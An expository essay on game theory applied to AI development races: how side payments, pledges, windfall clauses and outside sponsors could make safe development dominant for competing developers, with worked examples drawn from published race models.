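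Unequal players create a fairness problem. Willis and colleagues consider a dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives one player 9 and the other 3. The arrangement that lets both keep the largest share leaves them with 6 each, because the richer player has to give up more than the poorer one needs as an incentive. If the richer player kept the surplus, it would want to defect. They suggest sending the surplus to a "lawyer", who would divide it among the players that cooperated and could bring the result to 8 and 4. But the lawyer would have to know who cooperated, which requires the inspection of conduct that profit sharing avoids.

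In many settings nobody can write down the payoffs in advance. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate the threshold by letting simulated players learn, in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They first train the players to pursue their own rewards, then gradually increase the share that each gives away. In a game where seven players pick apples that regrow only if some remain, average total rewards rose from 295 when players kept 33 percent of their own rewards to 540 when they kept 29 percent. In another, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the threshold lay between 25 and 29 percent. One player in that game cleaned full-time, picked no apples and received only its share of the others' harvest. In a third game sharing did not help, because the total was highest when one player defected.

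### A windfall clause

Developers could also promise their profits to good causes instead of to each other. To spread the benefits of AI, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies commit to donating a large part of their profits if those profits ever become extremely large. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) ask in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* whether such a clause would also make a race safer.

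They build on a race model published by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016. Each firm has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. A disaster leaves every firm with 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much a firm minds losing. If the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second firm divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

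Under the clause, the winner donates a share τ of the prize. Firms value a donated unit at only 1 − w, where w measures how much they dislike the donation. If the winner's safety level is s, the payoffs are

- (1 − τw)s for the winner, and
- [(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − w)]s for each loser.

With a full pledge (τ = 1), both are (1 − w)s. Winning is then worth no more than losing, so firms have no reason to cut safety. The clause takes effect only if every firm signs, so no firm is bound while a rival is not.

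Firms gain from a full pledge if they don't dislike the donations too much. With two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and e = 0.5, the model's formulas give a 23 percent chance of disaster without the clause. A full pledge then raises expected payoffs if w is below 0.42. With five firms, the chance of disaster is 45 percent and the limit on w rises to 0.67, so firms would sign even if they would rather see a rival win than the money donated. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous.

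Their claim that firms would rarely want to withdraw later is less convincing. Once capabilities are known, a leader bound by a full pledge gets a payoff of 1 − w, while without the clause its payoff would equal its safety level. In the two-firm example with w = 0.4, the leader would be better off without the clause whenever that safety level would exceed 0.6, which happens 72 percent of the time. A smaller pledge agreed at that stage could be enough. If the leader's safety level would otherwise be 0.5, a pledge of 62.5 percent secures full safety and raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. But a leader that would be fully safe anyway gains nothing from any pledge, so a clause agreed early has to bind a firm that may later regret it.

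The model also assumes that the winner and the losers value the donations equally. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a reply to the original proposal, argues that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers and could intensify the race. If the winner's managers chose the causes, they might value the donated money almost as much as profit, while their rivals would see it as adding to the winner's power. Winning would then be worth nearly as much as before.

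Taking away the prize may leave other reasons to hurry. In Gan's model, suppose the contest is removed but each laboratory still ignores the danger it creates for the others. If full speed carries a 75 percent risk, removing the contest closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common speed rule. At a 25 percent risk, it closes 69 percent. These figures are higher than the averages over both orders of removing the contest and the disregard for others, but they are the ones that apply to a policy that removes only the prize.

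### Money from outside the race

Developers cannot raise the total payoff in any cell by paying each other, but an outsider can. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study a third party that cannot change the rules or fine anyone and can only promise payments that depend on what all the players do. They ask how much it must actually pay to make each player's action in a chosen outcome dominant, meaning never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better.

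Take the assurance game with R = 4, T = 3, L = 0 and P = 1, and suppose a sponsor promises 2 to any developer that is safe while its rival is not:

| Sponsor insures a lone safe developer | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Safe is now the dominant strategy for both developers, so both choose it and the sponsor pays nothing. The sponsor's promise works like insurance against being left behind. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that a sponsor can make an outcome dominant at no cost if and only if that outcome is already an equilibrium. The sponsor still needs to have the money, because the promise works only if the developers believe it.

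For any other outcome, the price is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to deviate. Mutual safety in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma therefore costs the sponsor 2(T − R), which it pays when both developers are safe. With R = 4 and T = 5, the price is 2, whether P is 1 or 3. P affects only the amount the sponsor must promise a lone safe developer, which it does not pay if both are safe.

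These prices are low because the sponsor can observe both developers. If it could reward each developer only for that developer's own conduct, it would have to pay each one the larger of T − R and P − L. That would cost 6 instead of 2 in the dilemma with P = 3, and 2 instead of nothing in the assurance game. The sponsor must also know the payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that when players have private information, a sponsor cannot in general make even an equilibrium dominant for free.

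Outside money can also help when the risk is so low that both developers earn more by racing than by being safe together. A payment of T − R brings each safe developer's total to T, which is more than P, so both gain. A government might think this worth paying for if an accident would mainly hurt people outside the industry.

A contract can also make a player that defects give up money that no other player receives, as Fligler proposes. If each developer forfeits 2 for being unsafe in the first dilemma, a lone unsafe developer gets 3 and mutual unsafety gives each −1. Safe is then dominant, so both developers choose it, still get 4 each and forfeit nothing. The forfeit must exceed the same two gaps as a conduct payment, but it lowers both developers' payoffs from mutual unsafety, which payments between them cannot do.

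Destroying forfeited money avoids a problem that can arise when three or more players pay fines to one another. In one of Fligler's examples, each unsafe player pays a fine of 2 to the other unsafe players, so when all three are unsafe, each pays 2 and receives 2. A player that switches to Safe saves the 2 it was paying but loses the 2 it was receiving, and all three playing Unsafe remains an equilibrium. A forfeit avoids this only if the enforcer can take the money and keep it from every player.

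## How large the payments must be in published race models

Equal conduct payments make Safe dominant once they exceed both T − R and P − L. In published models of AI races, those gaps depend mainly on who suffers when something goes wrong and how quickly developers can respond to each other.

### A race for a prize of 100

In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, companies that make the same choice in every round have R = 59, L = 5.4, T = 121.6(1 − p) and P = 68(1 − p), where p is the risk of a setback. These values are averages over the race's possible lengths. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

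| Setback risk p | T | P | T − R | P − L | Gain from mutual safety, R − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 50.4 | 55.8 | −2.2 |
| 0.3 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 26.1 | 42.2 | 11.4 |
| 0.6 | 48.6 | 27.2 | −10.4 | 21.8 | 31.8 |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 6.8 | −46.8 | 1.4 | 52.2 |

At a risk of 0.1, payments above 55.8 make Safe dominant, but each company then ends up with 59 instead of 61.2, so both lose by the deal. At 0.3 the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and payments above 42.2 solve it. With payments of 43, the payoffs are:

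| p = 0.3, both offer 43 | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 59, 59 | 48.4, 42.1 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 42.1, 48.4 | 47.6, 47.6 |

At 0.6 and 0.9 the race is an assurance game. A company that is sure its rival will be safe needs no payment, because T is already below R. The payment matters only to a company that fears its rival will be unsafe. To make Safe the better choice even against an unsafe rival, it must exceed 21.8 at 0.6 and 1.4 at 0.9. The payment needed is therefore smallest where the companies have the most to gain from mutual safety.

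P − L determines the required payment in every row, because a lone winner has more to lose from a setback than a company that shares the prize. A company that switches from Unsafe to Safe gives up 62.6 whatever its rival does: half the prize, plus 12.6 in earnings during the race. It also avoids the risk of a setback, which would lose it an average of 121.6p against a safe rival but only 68p against an unsafe one, so the payment has to be large enough for the case where the rival is unsafe.

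Dominance is a demanding standard, and a company with some confidence in its rival needs less. If it puts probability q on its rival being safe, it prefers Safe when

x > q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − L).

The payment must exceed an average of the two gaps, weighted by trust. At even odds, the threshold at a risk of 0.6 falls from 21.8 to 5.7, and at a risk of 0.9 the company needs no payment. Trust lowers the threshold less at a risk of 0.3, from 42.2 to 34.2, because both gaps are large.

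These figures assume that an unsafe company can always pay what it owes. In this race, a winner that suffers a setback loses all its earnings. If it has no other money, its safe rival gets the promised payment only when there is no setback, which has probability 1 − p, so the payment must exceed 68 − 5.4/(1 − p). The required payment rises from 42.2 to 60.3 at a risk of 0.3, and from 1.4 to 14 at a risk of 0.9. Money set aside before the race would bring it back down.

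Reducing the race to two choices is a bigger problem, because the companies choose again in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han show that when companies can use more flexible strategies, always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they study (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9). A company that is unsafe in one round and safe in the others finishes half a step ahead of a rival that is always safe and takes the whole prize at little risk.

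Suppose the race lasts exactly nine rounds, p is 0.9, and a company loses its payment if it is unsafe even once. Against a rival that is always safe, a company that is unsafe in one round runs a 10 percent risk of a setback and gets 99.4 on average, compared with 59 if it stays safe. The payment must then exceed 40.4, not 1.4. If the rival is unsafe in one round, a company that is always safe gets 8.6, while one that is unsafe twice gets 89.1 on average, so the payment must exceed 80.5. When p is 0.1, the corresponding figure is about 101. The companies must therefore promise each other sums close to the prize to make complete safety the best reply to any fixed plan the rival might follow.

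On the other hand, repeated choices also allow a company to answer its rival's conduct. Among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare, the only equilibrium at a risk of 0.9 is for both companies to start Safe and then copy each other's last move, which keeps both of them safe throughout. At 0.1 and 0.6, the equilibrium strategies all start Unsafe, and the companies are then unsafe in every round. (How people actually played is a separate matter.)

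### When the prize dwarfs everything else

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race for "AI supremacy" in some field. A safe developer needs W rounds to reach it. An unsafe developer works s times as fast, so it needs W/s rounds. In each round the developers also share a market in proportion to their speed, and safe developers pay a cost. An unsafe developer has a probability p of suffering a disaster that wipes out its own earnings but nobody else's.

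If supremacy is near, the final prize B is so large relative to the number of rounds that market income hardly matters. The model measures payoffs per round, so finishing sooner is worth more. Write v for B/W. Then, leaving out the small terms:

- R = v/2, since two safe developers share the prize.
- L = 0.
- T = (1 − p)sv.
- P = (1 − p)sv/2.

Developers get higher payoffs when all are safe than when all are unsafe if p > 1 − 1/s. Han and colleagues call this the socially preferred outcome, although they count only the developers' own payoffs. In their model, developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, and safe behavior prevails only when p > 1 − 1/(3s). Between those two values, developers would do better if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. With s = 1.5, this range runs from p = 0.33 to p = 0.78. In a simulated population of 100, everyone is unsafe 81 percent of the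 time when the risk p is 0.75, and almost never when it is 0.9.

Below the zone, the benefit of speed outweighs the risk, and Han and colleagues warn that regulators would do harm by enforcing safety there.

Wherever mutual safety is worth more to the developers, P − L is the larger gap. Since L is close to zero, the price is simply P, which equals (1 − p)s times R. It falls from all of R at the bottom of the conflict zone to one third of R at the top. The upper boundary also has a simple meaning for payments. Above it, Safe is the better choice against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Below it, a payment can bring about the same result if it exceeds the average of the two gaps. With s = 1.5, the payments per round are:

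| Disaster risk p | Game | Payment for dominance | Payment at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | 90% of R | 85% of R |
| 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | 75% of R | 62.5% of R |
| 0.75 | Assurance game | 37.5% of R | 6.25% of R |
| 0.9 | Assurance game | 15% of R | None |

At a risk of 0.75, mutual safety is already an equilibrium, but the simulated developers seldom reach it. In this model, a payment of slightly more than 6 percent of R would be enough to shift the developers toward safety. Making Safe the dominant strategy would require a payment six times as large.

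If supremacy is very distant, the prize hardly affects the payoff per round and developers compete mainly for market income. With the parameters that Han and colleagues use, R is 1, L is 0.6, T is 2.4(1 − p) and P is 2(1 − p). At a risk of 0.55, the payment for dominance is 30 percent of R, compared with about 68 percent in a short race at the same risk and speed. In the model, nobody uses the product of a developer caught being unsafe, and a safe rival takes the entire market for that round. So at this risk, a 13 percent chance of being caught in each round is enough to make Safe dominant without any payment.

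### When developers can watch and respond

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause (0) to racing (1). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between those two. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge has reached. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Firms can race, or they can "pace" by advancing together at speed g.

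The danger of racing may grow as the firms get further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make perpetual racing as valuable as it is under the actual risk. Two cutoffs separate the low, intermediate and high levels of risk mentioned earlier. When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint from an even start is not. When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

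When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms consider this extra growth worth the danger, so neither would benefit from payments that slow them down. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. Racing can therefore persist at hazards where both firms would prefer that they both pace.

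One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Let the hazard be a constant 0.9 whenever either firm is ahead of safety. To compare this with a simple race game, suppose first that each firm must choose one speed and keep to it forever. In multiples of the initial rate of profit, the payoffs are:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
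| **A paces** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **A races** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer gains 0.017 by racing when the other paces (T − R) and 0.088 by racing when the other also races (P − L). To make pacing dominant, the payment must exceed the larger gain, 0.088, which is about 22 percent of the value of mutual pacing.

But if each firm can see what the other is doing and respond at once, pacing is an equilibrium without any payment. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race forever if either starts racing. A firm that starts racing never gets the payoff T, because its rival immediately does the same, so it is choosing between 0.400 from mutual pacing and 0.345 from mutual racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat of a race sustains permanent pacing exactly when mutual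 pacing is worth at least as much as mutual racing. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium under that limit on the hazard.

With a constant hazard, the once-and-for-all version is a prisoner's dilemma throughout the region where the responsive version has both equilibria. The firms' ability to respond therefore makes restraint possible without a payment, but two firms that expect a race will still have one. Payments could help them leave that equilibrium. In the paper's own version of this example, the hazard rises with the distance ahead of safety but has the same effective value of 0.9. A firm slightly ahead of its rival can slow down until the rival catches up and then resume the race. Against a rival that always races, this gives it 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing throughout. A payment worth just over 0.005 would make this temporary slowdown worthwhile,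 but a lasting one would require a larger payment.

The threat is weaker when firms can hide their capabilities. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before a new model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that it keeps even after the rival responds. In the intermediate region, pacing can be sustained only if the lag is short enough, and with the numbers above the limit is about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a racing firm advances by 0.61 and a pacing firm by about 0.30.

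With a lag of 1, secret racing is worth 0.410 and pacing 0.400, so deterring secret racing takes a payment of slightly more than 0.010, which a firm would forfeit when its racing is discovered. The required payment rises towards T − R, or 0.017, as the lag grows. A payment of that size would only make pacing an equilibrium again. Making pacing dominant for firms that cannot respond would still take 0.088.

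In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. If news of a stop travels very slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time. If the news travels faster, but still not instantly, each firm would like to stop second, once it knows that the other has stopped. The model also allows for a rival that never stops. In the version where immediate mutual stopping would be best for both firms, every equilibrium ends in disaster if the firms think such a rival is likely enough. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. A payment for stopping would therefore need a deadline, because a firm that could collect the same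 sum whenever it stopped would still have a reason to stop second.

### Which game is the race?

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. If sabotage is an option, a payment for developing safely is not enough, because a country could collect it while attacking its rival's projects. The promised payment would also have to reward leaving the rival alone.

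*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the danger of losing control changes the game. Suppose winning with a controllable AI is worth 1, losing to a rival with one is worth −1, and neither side racing is worth 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The winner loses control of its AI with probability p, in which case both sides get −d. Racing alone is then worth (1 − p) − pd. If p exceeds 1/(1 + d), this is below zero and the race is an assurance game. A risk above 10 percent is enough if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a risk above 1 percent is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

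The essay replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who holds that deterrence fails unless the risk is well above 50 percent. That figure is right only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. Ash also argues that a side that stops cannot retaliate if its rival secretly builds a controllable AI, and this point is harder to answer. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, but maintains that once both sides are sure of each other, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement.

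In the essay's model, the size of the disaster does not affect the payment needed for dominance. P is −pd and L is −(1 − p) − pd, so P − L is 1 − p. If the rival races, the danger exists whether or not the country races too. A larger disaster makes a country less willing to race alone, but it does not reduce the payment needed to make it stop while its rival races. If money is worthless after the disaster, the payment has value to the recipient only with probability 1 − p, so it must exceed 1, the full value of winning, at every level of risk below certainty.

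A larger disaster does reduce how much trust each side needs in the other. Without payments, a country in this model prefers to stop if it believes the probability that its rival will also stop is above (1 − p)/(pd). With a 10 percent risk and a disaster 99 times as bad as winning is good, a probability of about 9 percent is enough. At such stakes, it may cost far less to give each side a little confidence in the other than to make Safe dominant.

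Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same cancellation. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. With probability π it is safe and the first to deploy gains V, less a share S for the other. Otherwise both lose D. Deployment costs the leader I. The expected payoffs are

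- (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I for the leader
- SπV − (1 − π)D for the follower.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both roles, so it doesn't affect which one is better. Tan therefore finds a "suicide region" in which a player deploys despite expecting to lose from doing so. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

For example, let π = 0.8, V = 100, S = 0, D = 1,000 and I = 10. Leading is then worth −130 and following −200, so a player that has to choose between them will lead. But if neither deployed, both would get 0, so deploying against a rival that would hold back lowers a player's payoff from 0 to −130. Tan leaves this comparison out by treating the rival's acceleration as given. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models the choice before the race begins and, as Tan reports, finds that cooperation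 becomes stable when the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Both results can be correct because they rest on different assumptions about whether a developer can still influence, or at least wait for, its rival's decision.

Payments must be larger under Tan's assumption. A player in the example needs more than 70 to prefer following to leading, an amount that rises with the prize but does not depend on D. Deterring every deployment that would leave the two players worse off in total would take a payment of 400, their combined expected loss from a catastrophe. A player also needs more to follow if it believes that it is the more careful of the two. If it thinks its rival's AI would be safe with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, following looks worse by 100, and the payment must exceed 170. This extra amount grows with D, so the developers most worried about a catastrophe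 could be the most expensive to hold back.

Some evidence suggests that leading companies would prefer to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined. He said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers fit both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both games prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether each company would race if it were sure the others would wait.

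In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) questions whether going fast is clearly good even for a selfish developer. If it is not, R may exceed T and L may exceed P, and developers would gain more from understanding their own position than from a payment.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, whether states race depends on the size of the danger and on who is ahead. Each state either pauses or races, with a 15 percent risk of disaster if it races and wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 when the winner takes everything. The harm from a disaster, C, is measured on the same scale. According to their formulas, two evenly matched states that are fairly sure how much capability superintelligence requires are forced to race if C is below about 1.6. They face a trust game if C is between about 1.6 and about 8.9, and above that each would pause even if the other raced.

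The payment needed to make pausing the dominant strategy is 0.215 when C is 1, or 43 percent of what each state expects from a mutual pause. When C is 5, it is 0.106. Unlike in the essay's model, the payment falls as the disaster gets worse, because a state that pauses still has a chance of winning. Pausing against a rival that races lowers the overall risk from 15 to about 12 percent.

If one state has a large lead, Roussel and colleagues find a different situation, which they call Subversion. The frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. With a lead of 0.3 on their scale and C = 2, the laggard gains about 0.053 by racing while the frontrunner pauses. Only the laggard needs a payment, so no promise from the laggard offsets it and the frontrunner must actually pay. The frontrunner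 still benefits, because the laggard's pause is worth about 0.19 to it.

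## Would two self-interested developers make the offers?

Large enough promises of payment can make Safe dominant, but each developer chooses its own promises and would rather receive money than pay it. Coase's argument suggests that costless bargaining should still lead them to an efficient deal. But Jackson and Wilkie show why two players can fail to reach the outcome that is best for them together, even when contracts cost nothing to write.

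### Competing offers

The model has two stages. First, both players announce at the same time what they will pay each other for each combination of actions. Then they see both announcements and choose their actions. A promise binds the player who makes it, whether or not the other player agrees. An outcome is supportable if it occurs in an equilibrium of the two-stage game. That means the actions must be best replies to each other given the payments, and neither player can gain by announcing different payments.

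Jackson and Wilkie's main example is the game of contributions to a shared good, where R = 2, T = 4, L = −1 and P = 0. Each of two people can contribute one unit at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3, so a lone contributor gets 4 − 5 = −1 and two contributors get 7 − 5 = 2 each. With mutual promises of 2, contributing together is an equilibrium:

| Both offer 2 | B contributes | B does not |
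|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

But A can do better by changing its own promise while B's stays in force. Suppose A instead offers B 1.1 for each unit that either of them contributes:

| A offers 1.1 per unit, B offers 2 | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **A does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

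A is now better off not contributing, whatever B does. B contributes, because 0.1 is better than nothing. A ends with 2.9 instead of 2, and B with 0.1.

A offers to pay B for A's own contribution because B's promise of 2 gives A an incentive to contribute, and A wants to weaken that incentive. If A only cut its payment for B's contribution to 1.1, a second equilibrium would exist in which A contributes alone and gets 1. A's offer therefore has to depend on what both of them do, which makes it a joint-outcome payment. Jackson and Wilkie point out that such an offer is no more complicated than a promise to match only other people's gifts, and that donors sometimes offer to match all contributions.

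B has the same opportunity, so both promising 2 is not an equilibrium of the whole process. Every equilibrium of this example is inefficient, and in each one the players choose their offers at random.

### What a developer can guarantee itself

A player's solo payoff is the most it can guarantee itself when only it can offer side payments. If its offer leaves several equilibria, the solo payoff is based on the one that is worst for that player. In the example, A can offer slightly more than 1 for B's contribution, contribute nothing and keep almost 3. Each player's solo payoff is therefore 3.

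B cannot push A below this level by making promises. For each combination of actions, A can promise to return whatever B has promised it, and then add the offer it would have made alone. So with two players, an outcome is supportable only if each gets at least its solo payoff. No outcome of the contribution game satisfies this condition, because the solo payoffs total 6 and the players can get at most 4 between them.

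An outcome that was already an equilibrium before anyone made offers survives if and only if it gives both players at least their solo payoffs. In the assurance game with R = 4, T = 3, L = 0 and P = 1, the solo payoff is 4. A can promise to pay B 1.1 if B is safe while A is not. Safe then becomes dominant for B, A's best reply is to be safe as well, and A pays nothing. Mutual safety survives but mutual unsafety does not, so a developer can provide the same insurance as an outside sponsor. Side payments can also destroy an efficient equilibrium. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, an equilibrium that gives each player 2 disappears because each could get 3 by making offers alone.

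Other outcomes are stable only with payments, and those payments can give the player who receives them new opportunities. The complete test therefore recalculates each player's solo payoff with the rival's smallest supporting payments already in force. In one example, this raises the payoff a player can guarantee itself from 6 to 7.

### When mutual safety is supportable

These theorems give a simple condition for a symmetric dilemma in which mutual safety has the highest combined payoff, so that 2R is above T + L. If A alone can make offers, it has three options:

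- It can pay B to be safe and race itself. B could get P by racing too, so A must leave it at least that much and can keep T + L − P.
- It can commit itself to being safe and pay B to be safe as well. B could get T by racing against a safe rival, so A can keep 2R − T.
- It can offer nothing and get P.

Randomizing between actions cannot give A more than the best of these. Mutual safety is worth 2R to the pair, so however they divide it, at least one developer gets no more than R. R must therefore be at least as large as the solo payoff. It always exceeds 2R − T and P in a dilemma, which leaves the requirement that R be at least T + L − P. In other words, mutual safety is supportable only if

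R + P ≥ T + L.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose each developer pledges to pay the other T − R if it alone is unsafe, and A considers announcing something else. If A's plan leaves any chance that it will be safe, being safe gives it at most R against a safe rival and L + T − R against an unsafe one, which is less than R because 2R exceeds T + L. If A is certain to be unsafe, B can secure P by being unsafe too, so A gets at most T + L − P if B is safe and P if B is unsafe. None of these amounts exceeds R, so A gains nothing by changing its announcement.

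Jackson and Wilkie give two dilemmas that look alike but lie on opposite sides of this line. The table also applies the condition to a dilemma from Goranko and Turrini and to two race models, assuming that each developer makes one choice and keeps to it:

| Game | R, L, T, P | R + P | T + L | Mutual safety supportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and Wilkie, first | 2, −1, 4, 0 | 2 | 3 | No |
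| Jackson and Wilkie, second | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 4 | 4 | Yes, exactly at the limit |
| Goranko and Turrini | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| Fernández Domingos and Han, 30 percent risk | 59, 5.4, 85.1, 47.6 | 106.6 | 90.5 | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh, hazard of 0.9 | 0.400, 0.256, 0.417, 0.345 | 0.745 | 0.673 | Yes |

The difference between the two sums, R + P − T − L, is the quantity that conduct payments cannot change. Mutual safety is supportable when a developer has at least as much reason to be safe against a safe rival as against an unsafe one. (Jackson and Wilkie stress that supportability in general does not depend on whether actions are complements or substitutes. The two questions coincide in this small symmetric game.)

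The race models meet the condition because a lone racer has a great deal to lose. In Han and colleagues' race for a dominant prize, T is twice P and L is close to zero, so the condition reduces to R being at least P. Developers in that model could support mutual safety whenever they prefer it to mutual racing. The contribution game fails the condition because the second unit is worth less than the first, so letting the other player contribute alone is attractive. A race might resemble this game if safety meant producing research that every developer could use, and one laboratory's results made the next laboratory's less valuable.

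The theorems also confirm Coase's reasoning where only one side's conduct causes harm, as when a steel mill pollutes a laundry. The laundry can pay for exactly the reduction worth having, and the mill has no similar demand of its own. This is close to the case of a frontrunner that would pause anyway and pays a laggard to do the same.

Whether two firms with equal costs can collude depends on how they compete. They can support the monopoly price if they compete on price, but not if they compete on quantity, because each can then guarantee itself at least 80 percent of the monopoly profit through its own offers, and no division of that profit gives both firms that much.

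### Why payments large enough for dominance can unravel

A supportable outcome need not rest on dominant strategies. In Goranko and Turrini's dilemma, with R = 4, L = 0, T = 5 and P = 3, the smallest pledges that support mutual safety are 1. Slightly larger pledges of 1.1 remove the tie:

| Each pays 1.1 if it alone is unsafe | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 4, 4 | 1.1, 3.9 |
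| **A: Unsafe** | 3.9, 1.1 | 3, 3 |

Mutual safety and mutual unsafety are both stable. The same is true whenever R + P is strictly greater than T + L. Under the smallest pledge that supports mutual safety, a safe developer facing an unsafe rival gets L + T − R, which is less than P. Safe is therefore not dominant, and each developer still has to trust the other.

Equal conduct payments above 3 would make Safe dominant. Suppose both developers plan to offer 3.1, and A cuts its offer to 1.1:

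| A offers 1.1, B offers 3.1 | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 6, 2 | 3.1, 1.9 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 3.9, 1.1 | 3, 3 |

Safe is still dominant for A, because B's promise of 3.1 remains in force. B therefore knows that A will be safe, and its best reply is to be safe too, which pays 2 instead of 1.9. A's payoff rises from 4 to 6. B ends with 2, less than the 3 it would have had without any promises.

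Once B's promise has made Safe dominant for A, A no longer has to pay B enough to make Safe the better choice against an unsafe rival. A can pay just over T − R and keep the difference. B can reason in the same way, and if both cut their offers to 1.1, they are back in the assurance game above. Equal conduct payments cancel out, but each developer still gains by owing less.

Pledges don't have this weakness if a developer owes its pledge only when it alone is unsafe. If each developer pledges 3.1 on those terms, the payoff table is the same as with conduct payments of 3.1, so Safe is dominant. But neither developer owes anything when both are safe, so neither saves money by cutting its pledge. The earlier proof that A has nothing to gain still holds for any pledge between T − R and R − L, here between 1 and 4.

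A developer that fears that both will be unsafe has a reason to pledge more. If A pledges 3.1 and B only 1.1, Safe is dominant for B, and A's best reply is to be safe. A's larger pledge removes the equilibrium in which both are unsafe, at no cost to A. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, with a risk of 30 percent and each company keeping to one choice, pledges just above 26.1 would make mutual safety one of two equilibria. Pledges between 42.2 and 53.6 would make Safe dominant, and neither company would gain by changing its pledge.

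Self-interested developers could therefore keep safety dominant in these games, but only with joint-outcome payments, which require a court to observe both developers. Goranko and Turrini also object that when a promise depends on the promiser's own action, the promiser has a reason to avoid the action that triggers payment. For example, if A promised to reward B only when both were safe, A could avoid the payment by racing. The objection doesn't apply to the pledges described here, because A avoids paying by being safe.

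### Who goes first?

Even when mutual safety is supportable, the developers may never reach it. In Goranko and Turrini's dilemma, the solo payoff is 3, the same as each developer gets from mutual unsafety. By Jackson and Wilkie's test, mutual unsafety with no offers therefore also survives as an equilibrium. The developers then face a second trust problem, over the offers themselves, because neither gains by being the only one to make them.

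In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, again with constant choices, both companies stay unsafe in this way when the risk of a setback is between 0.132 and about 0.378. At higher risks, one company would gain by acting alone. At a risk of 0.5, for example, it could bind itself to be safe and pay its rival slightly more than 1.8 to be safe too. It would then get about 57 instead of 34.

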